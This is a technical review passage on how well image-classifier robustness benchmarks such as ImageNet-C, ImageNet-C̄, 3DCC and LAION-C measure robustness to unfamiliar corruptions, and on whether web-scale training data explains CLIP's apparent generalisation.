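2. They generated 100,000 candidate test sets of ten corruptions with five severities each. An ordinary network's average error on each candidate had to be within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C, so that the new test wouldn't simply be harder.
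3. They measured how far each new corruption was, in the feature space, from the nearest one in ImageNet-C, and averaged these distances for each candidate set.
4. They ranked the 30 corruptions by how much they contributed to this average and kept the top ten.

The final set includes checkerboard patterns, sparkles, concentric waves, several kinds of noise, and distortions like those seen through rippling water. Mintun and colleagues settled on the selection method before seeing any results for the augmentations they wanted to test.

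The table gives the error of ResNet-50 networks in percent. The last three columns are calculated from the published errors. Each gain is the reduction in error compared with ordinary training.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ | Share of gain remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
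| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix nearly tied on ImageNet-C, but the tie depends on the file format, because Mintun and colleagues used uncompressed images, which favour Patch Gaussian. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian lost seven eighths of its gain and AugMix only two fifths. DeepAugment with AugMix lost 7.7 points of its gain but still had the lowest error on both sets. The last three rows are less certain because other researchers had trained those networks with different settings.

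Mintun and colleagues also found that broad schemes kept a substantial part of their gains, and they attribute this to variety. The more kinds of image a scheme produces, the more likely one of them will resemble a new corruption. They also found that developers can add many dissimilar augmentations to a scheme with little harm.

However, the remaining gains come from only a few of the ten corruptions. AugMix cut the error on blue noise from 68.6% to 43.2%, which accounts for nearly half of its improvement on ImageNet-C̄. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that blue noise is similar in concept to impulse noise, which is in ImageNet-C, and that their distance measure may not have captured the resemblance. They calculate that, without blue noise and checkerboards, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian had practically no effect, with errors of 57.3% and 57.2% against 57.4% for ordinary training, while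 AugMix lowered the error by about three points, to 54.3%.

The new corruptions were not harder for every kind of network. The team tested five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation for their robustness, including a small vision transformer and a network pretrained on a very large image collection. Two did worse on ImageNet-C̄ than on ImageNet-C, by 0.1 and 1.1 points, and three did better, by 2.3 to 3.4 points. This makes it more likely that the augmentation schemes did worse on the new corruptions because their training images resembled those in ImageNet-C.

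Stylized-ImageNet lost two thirds of its gain, although its painted images don't look like any of the ImageNet-C corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it helps mostly with high-frequency corruptions, which are less common in the new set. A tactic can therefore suit a benchmark even if its training images look nothing like the benchmark's corruptions.

### Does training on one corruption help with another?

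A more direct measure of similarity is to train on one corruption and test on another. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, trained three copies of the same network: $m_1$ on corruption $c_1$, $m_2$ on corruption $c_2$, and a standard one on clean images only. For each network they calculated $R_c$, its accuracy under corruption $c$ divided by its clean accuracy. The overlap between the two corruptions is

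$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}.$$

The first fraction is the benefit on $c_2$ from training on $c_1$, divided by the benefit on $c_2$ from training on $c_2$ itself. The second fraction swaps $c_1$ and $c_2$. Suppose $R$ is 0.5 for the standard network under both corruptions and 0.9 for a network tested on the corruption it was trained on. If training on $c_1$ raises $R$ under $c_2$ to 0.7, and training on $c_2$ raises $R$ under $c_1$ to 0.6, the fractions are 0.5 and 0.25 and the overlap is 0.375.

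On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the noise types, the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped considerably. The pattern was very similar for two network architectures. Laugros and colleagues then split ImageNet-C into the eight types with the most overlap (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. They also found two corruptions that had no overlap with any of the 15. "Border" covers the edges of the image with a single shade, and "obstruction" covers a randomly placed square. The table gives corruption errors relative to AlexNet for ResNet-50 networks:

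| Training | Eight overlapping types | Other seven types | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| Adversarial noise | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four tactics helped more on the overlapping corruption types than on the rest, and three of them made the network worse on both border and obstruction. DeepAugment scored best on ImageNet-C's own corruptions but worst on border and obstruction.

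Overlap affects rankings because a benchmark with several similar corruptions counts the same ability several times. With equal weight for all 15 types, adversarial noise training reduces the error by 13.5 points and AugMix by 11.7. If the eight overlapping types counted as one, AugMix would have the larger reduction, 8.9 points against 7.0. This weighting is extreme, since blur and noise differ, but it shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of corruptions.

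Laugros and colleagues propose adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it doesn't overlap with those already there. The overlap score has a weakness for this purpose because it averages the effects in both directions. If training on one corruption helps with a second but training on the second hurts performance on the first, the two effects can cancel and give a score of zero.

### Corruptions that depend on depth

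ImageNet-C's software applies blur and fog without regard to how far away each object is. In a real photograph, distant objects disappear into fog first, and nearby objects blur more when the camera moves sideways. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, created 20 corruptions, called 3DCC, most of which take the geometry of the scene into account. For fog, they use a standard optical model:

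$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,\big(1-t(x)\big),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}.$$

$R(x)$ is the clean image at pixel $x$, $A$ is the colour of the fog, $d(x)$ is the distance to the object and $\beta$ sets the fog's density. With $\beta=0.05$ per metre, an object 10 metres away keeps 61% of its original light and one 60 metres away keeps 5%.

Ordinary photographs don't record distances, so for ImageNet the team used a network that estimates them. On another data set, they made corruptions with both estimated and true distances, and errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. They also compared their focus effects with images from commercial visual-effects software. A network's errors on the two had a correlation of 0.80, higher than the correlation for ImageNet-C's defocus blur, which blurs the whole image equally. This suggests that the team's corruptions are more realistic, but the images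 from the commercial software are also simulated.

Tactics that did well on ImageNet-C also tended to do well on the 3D version. But Kar and colleagues report that adversarial noise training had a better mCE than AugMix on ImageNet-C and about the same mCE on the 3D version. Adding DeepAugment to AugMix helped considerably more on ImageNet-C than on the 3D version.

In another experiment, they trained a network to predict which way each visible surface in a scene faces. Adding the flat corruptions to its training reduced its error by 10% on those corruptions (from 6.43 to 5.78) but by only 3% on the 3D ones (from 6.13 to 5.94). Adding 3D augmentations as well reduced the error on the 3D corruptions to 5.42. These augmentations covered focus, camera motion and lighting, which are also in the 3D test, so this further improvement is mostly evidence that training on corruptions similar to those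 in the test works.

A corruption can be more realistic without being unfamiliar. Kar and colleagues measured how strongly a network's errors correlated across different corruptions. The average correlation was 0.32 for pairs of 2D corruptions, 0.28 for pairs of 3D corruptions and 0.30 for mixed pairs. By this measure, the 3D corruptions differ from the 2D ones only slightly more than the 2D ones differ from each other.

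### Combined and automatically selected corruptions

Combining familiar corruptions, as in the earlier example of darkness with noise, also makes a new test. With 15 corruption types at six levels each, including "none", there are $6^{15}$ combinations, or about 470 billion.

In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) search for combinations of corruptions that cause many errors while keeping the images close to the originals. People may not recognise a heavily degraded image either, so a failure on it isn't informative. The search looks for the Pareto front, which is the set of combinations that no other combination beats on both criteria. If one combination lowers accuracy by 30 points with a similarity of 0.8 and another lowers it by 25 points with a similarity of 0.7, the second isn't on the front. The search starts with random combinations, keeps the best ones, and repeatedly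 mixes and alters them.

The image experiments used speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation at six levels each, which gives $6^4=1{,}296$ settings. That was few enough to test every setting on 10,000 images and check the search against the full results. The fronts contained settings with one to four corruptions at once, so a benchmark that applies corruptions separately would miss some of the most informative failures.

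Across four benchmarks covering images, text and code, the search had to test between 35.8% and 89.3% of all settings to recover the front, so the reduction in testing was sometimes modest. Similarity to the original also doesn't measure how likely a combination is, because an image can stay easy to recognise under a combination that no camera would produce. All four image corruptions come from ImageNet-C and its tuning set, so Arif and colleagues test how known corruptions interact rather than testing a new kind of corruption.

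The long image streams in *RDumb* also combine corruptions, which the software applies in random pairs, according to Wang and colleagues. DeepBench, the tool from *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, is limited in a similar way to the combined tests because somebody still has to program any new kind of corruption.

### Splitting corruptions into training, validation and test sets

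Mintun and colleagues argue that researchers should divide corruptions into training, tuning and test sets, as they do with images. The augmentations are the training set, and the test corruptions should be unlike those in the other two sets. ImageNet-C is easy to overfit because it has only 15 types of corruption, so it needs a separate tuning set even though one can seem unnecessary with large image collections.

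ImageNet-C comes with four extra corruption types for tuning, but each is similar to one in the test. The same problem arises when researchers test on these four instead. *BIRD* (2025) transfers robustness from teacher networks to student networks. The teachers train on the 15 standard types, and the students' scores on the other four serve as evidence of general robustness. Two of those four, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, are not held-out corruptions by the strict definition, because the teachers have trained on three other kinds of noise and four other blurs.

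Leaving out corruptions one at a time has the same weakness. Yin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on all the corruptions but one and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 90.2% on impulse noise and from 56.8% to 85.0% on glass blur, both of which were similar to corruptions used in training. It barely changed on fog (90.0% to 90.6%) and fell slightly on brightness (94.9% to 94.1%), though these had less room for improvement. Geirhos and colleagues had found almost no transfer between two kinds of noise, but their distortions were much stronger.

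A better split keeps similar corruptions together, which the usual categories don't do reliably. For example, glass blur shuffles nearby pixels, and in both Yin's and Mintun's experiments it behaved more like noise than blur. Becker and colleagues note that benchmarks group corruptions by how the benchmark was designed rather than by what causes them in a camera. Grouping by cause would help keep a test relevant to real conditions, but corruptions with different causes can still affect a network similarly, so a split should also use a measure such as feature distance or overlap.

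Researchers could already do much of this with existing test sets, but few do. Wang and colleagues collected published results for methods meant to improve corruption robustness and found that studies of ImageNet models had used only ImageNet-C. Even two test sets may not be enough to tell which model is better. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of networks trained on ImageNet, VOLO-D3 had a lower mCE than MaxViT-S on ImageNet-C (46.9 versus 49.1) and on the 3D corruptions (45.9 versus 50.8), but a higher mCE on ImageNet-C̄ (47.8 versus 41.5).

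A fixed test set also stops being unfamiliar once researchers design for it. A developer who knows that ImageNet-C̄ contains checkerboards can add an augmentation that blanks out squares, and one who never looks at the list can still try twenty ideas and keep the one that scores best. A stricter test would generate new corruptions after the model is finished, for example by repeating Mintun's selection procedure with different filters. The result would still apply only to corruptions like the ones generated, and the procedure selects corruptions for their distance from ImageNet-C, regardless of how often they occur in real photographs.

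## Large web datasets: generalisation or earlier exposure

The tactics so far prepare a network for conditions missing from its training data. The main alternative is to collect so much data that it includes those conditions. Web-scale training takes this approach, using hundreds of millions or billions of largely unfiltered items from the internet. If one photograph in 10,000 shows dense fog, ImageNet's 1.28 million training images contain about 128 foggy ones, while a collection of 400 million contains 40,000. Models trained on web-scale data do well on ImageNet-C, but they may have seen similar corruptions during training.

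### Noisy Student and CLIP

Noisy Student (Xie et al., 2020) first trains a teacher network on labelled ImageNet images. The teacher predicts labels for 300 million unlabelled photographs, and a student network of equal or greater size trains on both sets. The teacher labels clean images, but the student trains on randomly altered ones, so it has to give the same answer despite the changes. The student then becomes the teacher for another round. Networks trained this way made far fewer errors on ImageNet-C than earlier ones. However, the method combines extra photographs with strong augmentation, so this result doesn't show how much the photographs contributed.

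In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their captions. It turns images and text into vectors and learns to place each image near its own caption and away from other captions. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest, so it needs no training on ImageNet. CLIP did much better than ImageNet-trained networks on several tests of unfamiliar images.

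One explanation is that a network trained on varied data learns to recognise objects under new conditions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that the test may instead be closer to the training set, which already contains noise, blur and compression. The two explanations predict different results if researchers remove images with these corruptions from the training set and train again.

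Fang and colleagues found in 2022 that CLIP's effective robustness came from the distribution of its training data, and that the number of images, the captions and the training objective contributed little. They didn't identify which property of the distribution was responsible.

### Removing the closest training images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested one possible explanation for CLIP's performance, that its training data contains images closely resembling the test images. They used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and measured the similarity of two images by the angle between their CLIP vectors. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

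Accuracy was higher on test images that were more similar to the training data. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's classes, a CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of sketches whose nearest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate in the training data. This correlation doesn't prove that exposure caused the higher accuracy, because a clear drawing of a popular subject may be both common online and easy to recognise.

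The team therefore deleted some of the LAION images and trained CLIP again on the rest. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was even more similar to the test image. By this measure, CLIP's training images were then no closer to the test images than ImageNet's were.

The procedure removed 8.3 million close matches to ImageNet-Sketch from about 200 million training images, and CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, it removed 5.7 million images, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. A model that followed the trend among ImageNet-trained networks and had the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would get only about 14% on the sketches. Close matches therefore explain a small part of CLIP's advantage.

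But the procedure left many sketches in the training set. For a test sketch of a dog, it removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats and chairs, from which CLIP could still learn what drawings look like.

### Removing a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole rendition style, which includes drawings, paintings and flat graphics. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and kept only images that the classifiers could assign with 98% precision. Using the same classifiers, they found that at least 6.4% of the pruned training data from the 2023 study was still renditions, more than 11 million images.

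They then trained CLIP models on sets of about 57 million images. The table gives accuracy in percent on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong style.

| Training images | Tested on photographs | Tested on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

On most rendition tests, the model trained only on photographs scored about 0.4 times as high as one trained on a random sample of the same size. This ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so collecting more photographs did not close the gap over that range. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions restored accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a point.

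Training on photographs did help somewhat. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

The two studies are compatible if CLIP can learn a style from some objects and apply it to others, but can't learn it well from photographs alone. For example, training on sketches of cats and photographs of dogs might be enough for CLIP to recognise sketches of dogs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023 but didn't test it.

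Neither study removed noisy, blurred or compressed photographs, so the evidence on corruptions is indirect. The same experiment would be harder to do with corruptions. People can usually tell a drawing from a photograph, but blur is a matter of degree, and most photographs on the web have gone through some JPEG compression. Corruptions may also transfer differently, since a slightly blurred photograph is much closer to a sharp one than a sketch is. The results make earlier exposure a serious explanation for high ImageNet-C scores, but they don't measure how much it contributes to them.

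### LAION-C

Instead of removing familiar images from training, Li and colleagues designed a test with distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web. LAION-C has six:

- **Mosaic** replaces small tiles of the image with other photographs of similar average colour.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the image sideways and moves its colour channels out of line.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image as short, bent strokes in the local average colours.
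- **Geometric shapes** covers the image with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
- **Stickers** pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** changes the brightness of the cells of a 14-by-14 grid in an alternating pattern.

Each distortion has five intensity levels. The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set, with its detailed classes merged into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and tool, so that people could take the same test. With 16 classes, random guessing would get 6.25% right. Each class has 273 photographs, for a total of 131,040 distorted images.

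The team tested 58 vision models on the benchmark, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that accept images and text. These two classified a sample of 48,000 images into the same 16 classes.

### Is LAION-C less familiar than ImageNet-C?

Li and colleagues give three arguments that web datasets already contain the kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C. For one of them, they searched LAION for the names of those corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar images. The search shows that web data contain such corruptions, but not how often. It also doesn't show that LAION-C's distortions are absent. Photo mosaics and glitch art are familiar online, and the code for LAION-C's glitch distortion was inspired by a public program for making glitch art.

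They next cite LAION-C's greater difficulty. Strong models all scored about equally well on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but their scores on LAION-C were lower and varied widely. But an image can be hard to classify without being unfamiliar. At the highest intensity, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, which would make recognition difficult even for a model trained on many such images. The team also adjusted the distortions so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than chance at the highest level. Low scores were therefore partly a product of the design. By contrast, Mintun and colleagues matched ImageNet-C̄ to ImageNet-C in difficulty.

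The last argument uses the Fréchet Inception Distance, calculated here from the features of a CLIP model. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. With a single feature, the measure would be

$$(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature in each set.

The Fréchet distance barely changes when a small fraction of the training images are of a rare kind. Suppose ordinary images have mean 0, distorted ones have mean 10, and both have standard deviation 1. The distance between them is 100. If 0.01% of the training images have the same distortion, the training mean rises to 0.001 and the distance falls only to 99.98. Yet in a collection of two billion images, 0.01% is 200,000 examples, probably enough to learn from. Mintun and colleagues used the distance to the *nearest* training augmentation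 for this reason. The Fréchet distance supports the claim that LAION-C looks less like typical web images, but it can't show that the distortions were missing from training.

A fourth experiment may be better evidence of novelty, although Li and colleagues ran it to check that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify. They took a large vision transformer pretrained on two billion LAION images and fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the LAION-C distortions. The table gives its average accuracy in percent, along with the best results for people and for the models in the paper's main comparison.

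| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Best person | Best model without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

Fine-tuning on these distortions raised accuracy on the strongest vertical lines from 19.4% to 90.0%, which suggests that pretraining had not covered them well. Accuracy on undistorted images was 99.8% before fine-tuning and 99.2% after, so the gains don't come from generally better recognition. Comparing them with the gains from fine-tuning on ImageNet-C would strengthen the evidence. The case for novelty is weakest for the luminance checkerboard, because another model reached 98.6% on it without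 any such training.

Fine-tuning also shows that a corruption can be difficult even when it is not new to the model. Even after training on mosaics, the model got only 47.7% right at the highest intensity. For stickers the figure was 14.3%, not far above chance.

Accuracy before fine-tuning is uncertain for geometric shapes and stickers, because the paper's breakdown by intensity doesn't match its overall figures. For shapes, the breakdown averages 12% instead of 64.4%. For stickers, it averages 45% before fine-tuning and 61% after, instead of 24.6% and 67.4%, so the gain may be closer to 16 points than to 43. The figures for the other four distortions agree closely.

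### People and models on LAION-C

Nineteen people each classified 600 images in a darkened laboratory, for a total of 11,400 trials. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. The practice images had different distortions from the test images, to keep people from adapting before the test. But during the test, each person saw 300 images with one distortion and then 300 with another, so they could get used to each distortion, which a model with fixed weights can't do.

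These are the overall scores from 2025, averaged over distortions and intensities:

| Model or observer | Accuracy on LAION-C (%) |
|---|---|
| EVA (giant) | 67.5 |
| EVA-02 (large) | 66.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 57.8 |
| Best human results | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 002) | 50.2 |
| Average person | 47.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet | 19.9 |

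The best human score combines the top performer's result on each distortion, since nobody saw all six. The best models beat this score, mostly because of their results on checkerboards, shapes and stickers. On mosaics, the best person beat every model in the comparison. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than the average person but worse than several specialised classifiers. Both versions date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

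The two leading models weren't trained on LAION. Their pretraining used merged collections of about 30 million and 38 million images, so evidence about what LAION contains doesn't establish what was new to them. Both learned by masked image modelling, in which a network predicts the hidden patches of an image. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps with partly covered objects. If so, the models' pretraining resembled the test, even if the training images contained no stickers.

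Other results give this idea mixed support. BEiT v2, another model trained by masking, scored 43.8% on stickers, compared with 22.4% for a CLIP model of similar size. But it scored only 11.8% on geometric shapes, which also cover the object.

People and models also made different mistakes. Error consistency measures how much more often two observers are both right or both wrong than chance would predict:

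$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of such agreements and $p_e$ the expected share. If two observers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of images. If they actually agree on 76%, then $\kappa=0.08/0.32=0.25$. For people and models on LAION-C, $\kappa$ was at most about 0.45, where 1 would mean the same mistakes on the same images.

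Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on different cues than people do. One likely cue is the background, which can reveal a boat or a fish when stickers hide the object. But only one person classified each image, so the experiment can't show how well two people would agree. It is therefore hard to say how much of the disagreement between models and people is specific to machines.

### Rarity depends on the training set

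The same benchmark can measure different things depending on a model's training data. A ResNet-50 trained on clean ImageNet photographs has seen few if any strongly blurred images, but a model trained on web images may have seen many. If both classify 70% of these images correctly, only the ResNet-50's result is good evidence of robustness to an unfamiliar condition.

If rarity is judged by where the model operates, as Drenkow and colleagues judge it, a driving model that has learned to handle fog from 40,000 photographs is robust to fog, and its developer has no reason to discount the result. The fog score is weaker evidence when someone uses it to predict performance in a condition that the training data didn't cover, such as a fault in a new type of sensor.

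LAION-C is better suited to that second purpose, but its distortions, such as covering a scene with a thousand stars and circles, don't occur even rarely in normal imaging. A high score is evidence that a model copes with surprising images, but it doesn't establish that the model copes with natural corruptions such as snow.

The two tests rank models fairly similarly. Across 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so about 83% of pairs of models came in the same order on both benchmarks. This is some evidence that ImageNet-C scores reflect more than earlier exposure. The similar rankings could also reflect general accuracy, since a better classifier tends to do better on both.

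### Vision-language and video models in 2026

Studies of newer kinds of models often report retention, another name for the robustness score (corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy). Retention can rank models differently from accuracy because higher clean accuracy does not by itself raise retention.

Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, and SmolVLM2-500M, which has about a fifteenth as many weights. Both models answer questions about images and are small enough for phones or robots. Erol moderately blurred 100 images on which both had answered correctly, then asked again. Both retained 97% of their accuracy.

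On a standard set of clean questions, though, the larger model got 55.6% right and the smaller one 47.8%. If the same retention held for the full set, the blurred scores would be about 53.9% and 46.4%, still more than seven points apart. The sample is also too small to show that the two models are equally robust, because three new errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Erol also reports that 4-bit compression added 3 points of sensitivity to blur, again about three images.

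Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, tested video models under six ImageNet-C corruptions at three severities. They kept each model's weights fixed and trained a small classifier of the same design on its features. The three V-JEPA models had learned by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video, which is called latent prediction. VideoMAEv2 had learned by reconstructing the hidden pixels, and VideoPrism partly by matching videos to text.

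The table shows results on videos of kitchen activities. Accuracy on corrupted videos is calculated from the published clean accuracy and retention.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Retention | Retention without elastic transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 79.2 | 69.1 | 0.872 | 0.972 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 74.7 | 64.0 | 0.857 | 0.939 |
| V-JEPA 1 | 64.3 | 56.2 | 0.874 | 0.931 |
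| VideoMAEv2 | 54.0 | 43.7 | 0.810 | 0.902 |
| VideoPrism | 34.1 | 22.6 | 0.663 | 0.704 |

V-JEPA 1 has the highest retention, just ahead of V-JEPA 2.1, but its accuracy on corrupted videos is 13 points lower. V-JEPA 2.1 is therefore the better choice for a kitchen robot.

Without the elastic transformation, the order by retention matches the order by clean accuracy. Alrasheed and colleagues explain that this corruption pushes every model towards very low accuracy, so the most accurate models have the furthest to fall. That can't be the whole explanation, because the older model had higher accuracy on this corruption as well as higher retention. The averages imply that V-JEPA 1 classified about 38% of the elastically distorted videos correctly and V-JEPA 2.1 only about 29%.

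Features that barely change under corruption aren't necessarily useful. VideoPrism's features for clean and corrupted videos had an average similarity of 0.994, the highest of the five models, but its retention was the lowest. Small differences between features can distinguish one action from another, and corruption can erase those differences while changing the features little overall.

The same study partly tests whether more data explains the results. V-JEPA 2 trained on about 22 million clips and V-JEPA 1 on about 2 million, with the same architecture and objective, though V-JEPA 2 also trained for longer. On the kitchen videos, V-JEPA 2's clean accuracy was 10 points higher and its corrupted accuracy 8 points higher, but its retention was slightly lower. VideoPrism, which had the largest training collection, did worst on both measures. The amount of data alone therefore doesn't account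 for the differences in retention. But the comparison doesn't control for how many training clips were blurred, noisy or compressed, so it can't rule out earlier exposure.

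## Comparisons across many published models and papers

Researchers can test models that others have released, or collect results from published papers, instead of training new networks. Both approaches cover far more tactics than a single experiment could. But the models differ in many ways at once, and a fair comparison has to separate robustness from general accuracy.

### Effective and relative robustness

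Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two by comparing each model with the trend across ordinary models. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test images and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on a shifted test. Its effective robustness is

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

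where $\beta(x)$ is the accuracy on the shifted test that the trend predicts for a model with standard accuracy $x$.

To find $\beta$, they used only models trained on the standard ImageNet training set without a robustness tactic. They transformed both accuracies with the logit function, $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and fitted a straight line:

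$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x)=a\,\operatorname{logit}(x)+b.$$

Each shifted test has its own $a$ and $b$. On the ordinary percentage scale, the line becomes a curve.

The review by Drenkow and colleagues prints $\beta$ as a number that multiplies $\mathrm{acc}_1$, which gives different results. Under corruption, AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% to 21.6%, or 38% of its original value, while ResNet-50's falls from 76.1% to 41.6%, or 55%. With a multiplier of 0.55, AlexNet's expected accuracy under corruption would be about 31%, so it would look nine points less robust than expected, although both are ordinary models.

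For example, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix classifies 75.8% of clean images and 58.3% of corrupted images correctly. Taori and colleagues report an effective robustness of 14.2 points for this model, so the curve must predict about 44.1% accuracy on corrupted images for an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy.

A tactic can have positive effective robustness and still be useless, if it lowers accuracy on both tests but lowers it less than expected on the shifted one. The paper therefore adds relative robustness,

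$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f),$$

where $f'$ is the model with the tactic and $f$ the same model without it. In the example, $\tau$ is 58.3 − 41.6 = 16.7 points, so the tactic helps by both measures. Adversarial training often doesn't. On a test that requires correct answers across neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained ResNet-50s had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5. They did better than their low standard accuracy would predict and worse than a network trained in the ordinary way.

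Small values of $\rho$ on corruptions should be interpreted cautiously, because ordinary models don't all lie on the curve. Among those with a clean accuracy of about 76%, accuracy on corrupted images ranges from 41.6% to 46.7%, so a difference of a few points can come from architecture alone.

### From synthetic corruptions to natural shifts

The main study covers 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. It lists 78 ordinary models, 86 with a robustness tactic and 30 trained on much more data, which add up to 194, ten fewer than the stated total. The synthetic conditions include the ImageNet-C corruptions, both as published files and recomputed in memory. Seven other test sets contain only unmodified images, which the paper calls natural distribution shifts. They are two new collections of photographs (ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet), two sets of single video frames, two tests of consistency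 across neighbouring frames, and a set of images chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them.

Models with high effective robustness on synthetic corruptions did not consistently have it on the natural sets. Excluding the ordinary models, the correlation between effective robustness on corruptions and on natural sets was 0.24 for ImageNetV2 and −0.01 for ObjectNet, but 0.61 and 0.52 for the two sets of single video frames. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation between models, and one of 0.61 for about 37%. The ResNet-50 in the example was 14.2 points above the curve on corruptions but 0.1 points below it on ImageNetV2.

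Taori and colleagues conclude that current tactics bring little or no robustness to the natural shifts they tested. There are some exceptions, such as two ResNet-50 models tested on video frames from YouTube. The one trained on JPEG compression had a relative robustness of 6.3 points and an effective robustness of 5.4, and the one trained on Gaussian noise had 4.0 and 3.6. The paper does not establish why. Online video is usually compressed, so these frames may contain defects like those in the training images. The same tactics did not help consistently on the other natural datasets.

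Training on more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but its effect was small and uneven. On ImageNetV2, a model trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the curve and Noisy Student was 1.1 above, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below it. The most successful of these models reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

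### Augmentations that helped on natural images

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, reached a more favourable conclusion using four new data sets. The first, ImageNet-R, contains 30,000 renditions covering 200 ImageNet classes. The second contains photographs of shopfronts, with training images from North America and test images from France. The third contains photographs of clothing that vary in the size, viewpoint, zoom or visible part of the garment. The fourth contains 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr.

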